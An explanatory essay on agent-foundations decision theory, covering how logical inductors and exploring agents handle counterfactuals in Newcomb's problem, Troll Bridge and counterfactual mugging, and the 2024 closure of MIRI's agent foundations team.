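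The theorem allows for some harmless exploration, such as testing a $10 bill for bees, and an agent that accepts a weaker guarantee can explore less. Cohen and colleagues propose such an agent, which leaves exploration to a mentor. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking for help. But this requires a mentor who already knows which experiments are safe.

### A predictor that cannot foresee exploration

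Exploration can also mislead an agent when other parts of the world respond to predictions of what it will do. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent box that contains $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box ("one-boxing"), or left it empty if it expected the agent to take both ("two-boxing").

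In a variant known as "agent simulates predictor", the agent has much more computing power than the predictor and can work out what the prediction was. The forum post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* traces the problem to Gary Drescher and credits Vladimir Slepnev with a formal model. It also analyses a version in which both parties search for proofs. The predictor has stronger axioms, but the agent can search long enough to reproduce the predictor's entire calculation, so it can prove what is in the box. If the box is full, the agent proves that two-boxing brings $1,001,000, and if it is empty, $1,000. It two-boxes either way. The predictor can find a short proof of this, so it leaves the box empty, and the agent's extra computing power leaves it with $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

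An agent that learns by exploring reaches the same result in a different way. Suppose it faces the problem repeatedly, and the opaque box contains $1,000,000 multiplied by the probability the predictor gives to one-boxing. On 1% of rounds, which the predictor can't foresee, the agent takes the option it considers worse. While it usually one-boxes, the opaque box contains $990,000, so one-boxing brings $990,000 and two-boxing brings $991,000. The agent learns that two-boxing is better and switches. Once the predictor adjusts, the opaque box contains only $10,000. One-boxing now brings $10,000 and two-boxing brings $11,000, so the agent doesn't switch back.

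*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, a later forum post, describes this failure in agents that combine a logical inductor with exploration. Another post, *Predictable Exploration*, identifies the general problem, which is that exploration shows what happens when an agent takes an action unpredictably, but in cases like Newcomb's problem the agent needs to know what happens when it takes the action predictably. Making the exploration easy to predict can bring back the original failure, because if the agent's own inductor can also predict it, the agent again has no reliable beliefs about the actions it knows it won't take.

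Self-driving cars may face a milder version of this problem. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues imagine a trial in which a car drives carefully on randomly chosen days and aggressively on the rest. Other drivers don't know which days are which, so they treat the car the same way on both, and the trial may favour careful driving. But once many careful cars are on the road and drivers know that they are timid, people may cut in front of them more often. Journeys then take longer than the trial suggested, and careful driving loses some of its safety benefits.

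Bell and colleagues study reinforcement learners that estimate the value of each action. They prove that if such a learner explores endlessly, estimates values accurately in the long run and increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate, it can settle only on a policy whose actions are all the best available *given that policy*. In their version of Newcomb's problem, where p is the probability of one-boxing, one-boxing pays 10p on average and two-boxing pays 10p + 5. Two-boxing is better for every fixed p, so the learner can settle only on always two-boxing, which pays 5, even though always one-boxing would pay 10. Without endless exploration, the corresponding condition allows any policy that always takes the same action, so the learner could settle on either. These learners are not logical inductors, but they face a similar choice between exploring, which leads them to two-box,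 and relying on beliefs they never test.

Benson-Tilsen's 2016 scheme has no exploration step, and its guarantee doesn't determine what his agents would do against the weaker predictor. They might always one-box and receive $1,000,000, while the market for two-boxing predicts $1,000, or they might always two-box and receive $1,000, while the market for one-boxing predicts $0. Both outcomes satisfy the guarantee, which only requires accurate beliefs about the action taken.

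If the predictor is weak enough, some traders can compute what is in the box. While the agents are one-boxing, those traders will bet that two-boxing would bring $1,001,000, which is correct for a single unexpected two-boxing. They earn nothing from these bets until an agent two-boxes, so starting weights may decide whether they move the price far enough to make that happen. The competing forecast of $1,000 is wrong for that single case, though it matches what agents would receive if they two-boxed regularly. This forecast keeps the agents locked into one-boxing, which earns them $999,000 more per round than regular two-boxing would. One accidental two-boxing could end the lock-in by rewarding the traders that had predicted $1,001,000.

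## How do other attempts to get counterfactuals from inductive agents compare?

In Benson-Tilsen's scheme, once an agent has settled on going left, nothing it experiences can correct the market for "right". Other proposals differ mainly in what could correct such a belief. Some test a model or a promise against the agent's actual rewards, one uses the lengths of proofs, and another requires the belief to agree with the agent's conditional probabilities.

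### Testing whole models

Asymptotic decision theory (ADT) tests each model of the environment as a whole. The agent starts with a finite list of models, called embedders. An embedder takes an entire agent as input and returns a payoff, which may be random. Embedders can therefore describe worlds that contain predictors. In Newcomb's problem, for example, an embedder can put the same agent in the player's position and in the predictor's calculation.

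*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes how the agent makes each choice:

1. For each embedder, a logical inductor estimates what the agent itself would earn there. If this differs from what the agent expects to earn in reality by more than a small tolerance, which shrinks over time, the agent ignores that embedder for the round.
2. For each remaining embedder, the inductor estimates what an agent that optimised for it would earn in it. The agent picks the embedder with the highest estimate.
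3. The agent acts as that optimiser would, which means copying the best of a finite list of simple strategies.

If the payoff turns out worse than the embedder predicted, the embedder is less likely to pass the filter next time.

The filter alone would not prevent lock-in. Suppose one embedder predicts $5 for taking the $5 bill and $10 for taking the $10 bill, while another predicts $5 for the first and bees for the second. If the agent takes the $5 bill, it gets what both predict, so both pass the filter. ADT avoids lock-in because the agent then acts on the more optimistic embedder and takes the $10 bill, rather than exploring at random.

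Benson-Tilsen's proposal can also handle the weak predictor that leads exploring agents to two-box. The true embedder plugs "always one-box" into both the predictor's calculation and the player's position, and returns $1,000,000. If the agent learns to use this embedder, it settles on one-boxing.

Optimism fails badly if the list of embedders is infinite. For example, suppose a button always gives an electric shock. One embedder predicts a reward from the first press onwards, another predicts one shock and then rewards, another predicts two shocks and then rewards, and so on. However many shocks the agent has had, some embedder still predicts that the next press will give a reward, so the agent keeps pressing.

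The original paper on ADT claimed that the optimiser does at least as well in the long run as every strategy on its list. The later write-up gives a counterexample. An agent must take one of two boxes, and a predictor has put $1,000 in whichever box the optimiser will not take. One box is also shiny, which makes it worth an extra $10. The optimiser's beliefs about the untaken box are correct, but it can't profit from them, because the money is always in the box it didn't take. It ends up taking each box about half the time and earns about $5 a round, while always taking the same box would earn about $500.

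This counterexample may not apply to the original theorem, which concerned the limit of a series of agents. That limit may not be computable, in which case no environment could predict it. But the write-up also gives a more ordinary counterexample, in which the agent has to make the same move as a copy of itself. Two moves are equally good, so the original paper's version of the optimiser chooses each half the time, and the two copies often choose differently. The write-up leaves open a weaker conjecture about environments in which the optimiser never regrets what it was optimising for, and its author suspects this is false too.

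### Testing promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, leave the payoffs of untaken options undefined. They motivate this with an "adversarial offer", in which one option pays 0.5 and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. Whichever option the agent chooses, the other would have paid more, so no agent can know both payoffs and always choose the better one.

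In their theory, an agent faces a series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. Each time, it picks an option and estimates the reward. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. Oesterheld and colleagues require two things of the agent. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. And if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must have evidence against it. To get this evidence, the agent has to follow the hypothesis on some occasions, and the hypothesis's record over those tests,

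Σ (reward received − reward promised),

must fall without limit along the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

These requirements rule out permanent lock-in for cases like the two-trader market, where the safe action paid 0.5 and the risky one could pay 1 on 90% of days. An agent that always plays safe can't keep estimating more than 0.5. A hypothesis that recommends the risky action and promises 0.8 will therefore keep outbidding it, and the agent has to test it. As long as the test days are no worse than others, each test pays 0.1 more than promised on average. The hypothesis's record improves, so the agent has no grounds for rejecting it forever. The agent then has to raise its estimate to at least 0.8, which it can earn only by taking the risky action on at least three-quarters of days.

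Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Hypotheses also receive an allowance, for example 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis i in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so one that has lost everything can eventually bid enough to be tested again. But the allowance per round shrinks to zero, and so does the average overestimate it can fund. Benson-Tilsen's traders receive no allowance, and an optimistic trader that can't outweigh the pessimists may never have its forecast tested.

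In the long run, these agents take the 0.5 in almost every round of the adversarial offer, and they one-box in Newcomb's problem with a reliable predictor. Two such agents can also learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the theorem that shows this allows many other outcomes.

The tests carry the same risks as any compulsory exploration. The agent will test a hypothesis that predicts a high reward for pressing a dangerous button if the hypothesis has enough wealth to make the winning bid. The theory also considers only the reward for the current decision, not the effects on later ones. Benson-Tilsen's market is meant to be more general, because an agent could use the market's predictions with any utility function.

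Oesterheld and colleagues say that choosing actions by a Garrabrant inductor's expected utilities fails because of the problem of counterfactuals. Random choices would help, but they don't think rationality should require an agent to randomise. They conjecture that an inductor with pseudorandom choices could be used to build one of their agents.

### Measuring proofs

*Counterfactual Induction*, a forum post, develops an early conjecture that B is a counterfactual consequence of A if there is a short proof that A implies B. Such a proof can bear on an action whether or not the agent ever takes it. The post describes a variant of logical induction in which conditional beliefs are basic rather than calculated as ratios of other prices. People seem to reason this way. When asked how a timber shortage in Estonia would affect pencil prices, they imagine the shortage rather than divide one probability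 by another. Another reason to avoid ratios is that traders can distort them very cheaply when the price of the sentence being conditioned on is close to zero.

In this variant, the value of a sentence φ in an impossible world where A is true has an upper bound of roughly

(length of the shortest disproof of A and φ together) / (length of the shortest disproof of A).

Suppose the shortest disproof of A takes 1,000 symbols, but adding φ as a premise cuts this to 100. The value of φ is then at most 0.1. If φ doesn't shorten the disproof, the bound is 1.

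This bound can't serve as the value, because φ and its negation may both leave the disproof as long as before, and both would then have a value of 1. The post therefore adds conditions, including that the two values must sum to 1. The resulting "valuations" are not always probabilities, because the value of "one of these mutually exclusive events happens" can be less than the sum of the events' separate values. The author could show that four of the five conditions are compatible, but not that all five are.

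With this method, a theorem prover can keep correcting beliefs about "right" after the agent has gone left. But a short proof is not always a good guide to what an action would cause. In some versions of the five-and-ten problem, the spurious proof is shorter than the sensible one. Another problem, Troll Bridge, was devised as an objection to counterfactuals based on proof length.

### The troll's bridge

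*Troll Bridge*, a forum post that credits its results to the researcher Sam Eisenstat, describes an agent that wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll. Crossing safely is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

In the probabilistic version, the agent takes whichever action has the higher conditional expected utility, and stays put if the expected utilities are equal. It also follows a "chicken rule": it takes any action to which it assigns probability 0. This rule prevents the agent from being certain of its choice, so its conditional probabilities stay well defined. The troll blows up the bridge only if the chicken rule made the agent cross. Let Q be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up".

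1. Suppose that Q has a proof, but the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent believes what it can prove, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying put. Crossing did not look better, so the chicken rule must have made it cross.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and Q is true.
4. The agent can follow this reasoning itself, so it can prove that if Q has a proof, Q is true. By Löb's theorem, Q has a proof.
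5. The agent finds the proof and stays put.

The agent refuses to cross no matter how unlikely it initially thought an explosion was, and it would refuse even if the explosion reduced its score by only a millionth of a point. Lock-in, by contrast, depends on an agent's starting beliefs. If the troll also punishes random exploration, an agent that uses a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time and still stop once it discovers the proof.

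Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, begins with a theory whose only firm constraint is that an agent's belief about what would happen if it took an action must match what does happen if it takes that action. This is close to what Benson-Tilsen guarantees. Demski rejects the theory as too permissive. He argues that an agent's counterfactual expectations should also equal its conditional expectations, because otherwise the agent is open to a Dutch book, a series of bets that it accepts although together they guarantee a loss.

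For example, suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it will take some action. Its counterfactual expectation for the action is $10, but its conditional expectation is $4. A bookmaker offers a contract that pays $10 minus the agent's earnings if it takes the action, and nothing otherwise. Beforehand, the agent uses its conditional expectation to value the contract at 0.5 × (10 − 4), or $3, so it is happy to pay $2. When it chooses, it switches to its counterfactual expectations. It now expects to earn $10 if it takes the action, so it expects the contract to pay nothing whether it takes the action or not. It therefore sells the contract back for $1, losing $1 overall.

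The argument requires the agent to assign the action a nonzero probability. An agent that is certain it won't take the action would pay nothing for the contract, so its beliefs about that action can be as wrong as before.

Demski suggests keeping counterfactual expectations separate from conditional ones and arranging for the two to agree in practice, because an agent that simply used conditional expectations would never cross the troll's bridge. Suppose the agent expects 10 from crossing by either measure. If there were a proof of Q, the conditional expectation would drop to −10, but the counterfactual one could stay at 10. The agent might then cross because crossing looked good, so step 2 no longer follows. Without step 2 there is no proof of Q, and the conditional expectation also stays at 10.

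Demski had not found a way to build such an agent. One of his ideas was to use contracts that pay out if the agent takes an action and are refunded if it doesn't. Benson-Tilsen's markets already work this way. Demski thought someone might have worked out something similar for logical induction, but he, Garrabrant and Eisenstat couldn't quickly reconstruct it.

He uses Newcomb's problem, with a perfect predictor and prizes of $10 and $1, to show why refunds matter. One group of traders treats the contents of the boxes as fixed. If the chance of one-boxing is 50%, they forecast $5 for one-boxing and $6 for two-boxing. Another group expects the contents to match the choice, and forecasts $10 for one-boxing and $1 for two-boxing. The agent one-boxes and receives $10. If bets on two-boxing remain open, the first group, which dominates the market, now prices two-boxing at $11, and the second group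 probably loses its bets on $1. If the market refunds those bets, only the forecasts for one-boxing count, and the second group gains.

But when the market can predict the choice, both groups forecast the same payoff for the action taken. If the agent is sure to two-box, for instance, both forecast $1, so neither group gains money relative to the other and the agent can keep two-boxing. Demski expects that refunded contracts would still need something like the chicken rule to keep every action possible. They would also have to ignore proofs like the one about the troll, which ordinary conditional bets in a logical inductor don't ignore. As a different source of correction for AI systems, he suggests that a human could occasionally give feedback on actions the system didn't take, particularly where its expectations look badly wrong.

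In 2018 Nisan Stiennon, who had helped with the 2016 post, proposed taking counterfactuals partly from an inductor's beliefs on an earlier day, when it was less sure what the agent would do. He later marked the article as having major flaws.

### Facts that an inductor cannot set aside

Some decision problems depend on what an agent would have done if the facts had been different. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes one called "counterfactual mugging", in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. An agent that updates on seeing heads considers only the $10 loss and refuses. An updateless agent pays because it chooses its policy using the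 beliefs it had before the toss.

The predictor could use a distant digit of π instead of a coin. To choose a policy in the same way, the agent would need a state of belief in which the digit is still uncertain, even after it has computed the digit.

In a failed attempt at updatelessness, Garrabrant looked for a state of ignorance about logical facts in a universal Garrabrant inductor (UGI). He split the agent into a part that proves logical facts and a part that chooses a policy for responding to them. The second part used the UGI to estimate each policy's expected utility before receiving any of the facts. A UGI might seem to be ignorant of these facts because nobody feeds it theorems.

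The attempt fails because a UGI can predict the digits of π without representing them as arithmetic. A short program generates those digits, whereas a string that follows π for a long time and then departs from it usually needs a longer description. A powerful UGI given a string that begins like π will therefore predict that it continues like π. Garrabrant concluded that a UGI does not model uncertainty about what a computation will output.

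In 2017 Benson-Tilsen posed the search for a better starting point as the problem of "thin logical priors". A thin prior would contain enough information about the consequences of policies to be useful, and could learn from the results of computations when given them, but would not absorb new results just by running for longer. A UGI does absorb them, through its traders' own calculations. If a computation has already returned 0, there is no way to recover the probabilities the UGI would have assigned if the answer had been 1. Removing that one fact wouldn't be enough, since different traders may have reached it by different methods.

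One form Benson-Tilsen considered for a thin prior is a function that takes an action and returns a probability distribution over worlds. The 2016 algorithm outputs such a function, but the function isn't a thin prior because the algorithm's traders keep calculating too.

An agent that changes its mind as it learns facts may also want to change its own design. Before it knows the digit, it would like its later self to pay, but it can foresee that its later self will refuse. Demski and colleagues study conditions under which an agent has no motive to redesign itself, so that its properties "tile", or persist over time. In their simplest result, an updateless agent chooses its whole policy at once. If only its outward behaviour affects the payoff, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could choose the same behaviour directly.

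A more realistic agent chooses each action as the need arises and can't predict its later choices in detail. Demski and colleagues prove a similar result for this case, but with much stronger assumptions. For example, each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation. The agent must also know, or overestimate, how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is, which they compare to knowing the value of one's next chess move in advance. They call their results sketches. Their proofs use ordinary conditional expectations of the form "my utility, given that I do this", so they assume the agent has sensible beliefs about each action and don't explain how it would get them.

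These results are hard to adapt to logical inductors, because an inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost arbitrary and are therefore a poor basis for lifelong commitments. Demski and colleagues want an agent to ignore what it has learned only when doing so benefits it. Their example uses a biased coin and some practice tosses. The agent should take the practice tosses into account if the predictor does so when imagining the other outcome, and ignore them otherwise. If the agent does take them into account, it should pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11.

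It is also unclear what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. One could treat the inductor's entire list of prices as the observation, but a sentence stating all those prices is longer than any the inductor has priced so far. Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor to deal with this. Demski and colleagues conjecture that, with some further conditions, this inductor could support an updateless agent whose properties tile.

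### The end of the research team at MIRI

By the time that paper appeared in March 2025, MIRI had closed the team that worked on these questions. These proposals belong to agent foundations, a kind of theoretical research that became a main focus for MIRI in 2013, according to its history of its strategy. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) wrote that it had scaled back its ambitions for alignment research while reconsidering its strategy in 2021 and 2022.

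MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that Garrabrant and the rest of the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time, given how quickly AI was advancing. MIRI's leaders considered changing the team's focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's financial sponsorship, but decided to part ways. MIRI praised the team's work but was by then concentrating on persuading policymakers and the public to halt frontier AI development. One of the researchers who lost their jobs wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team.
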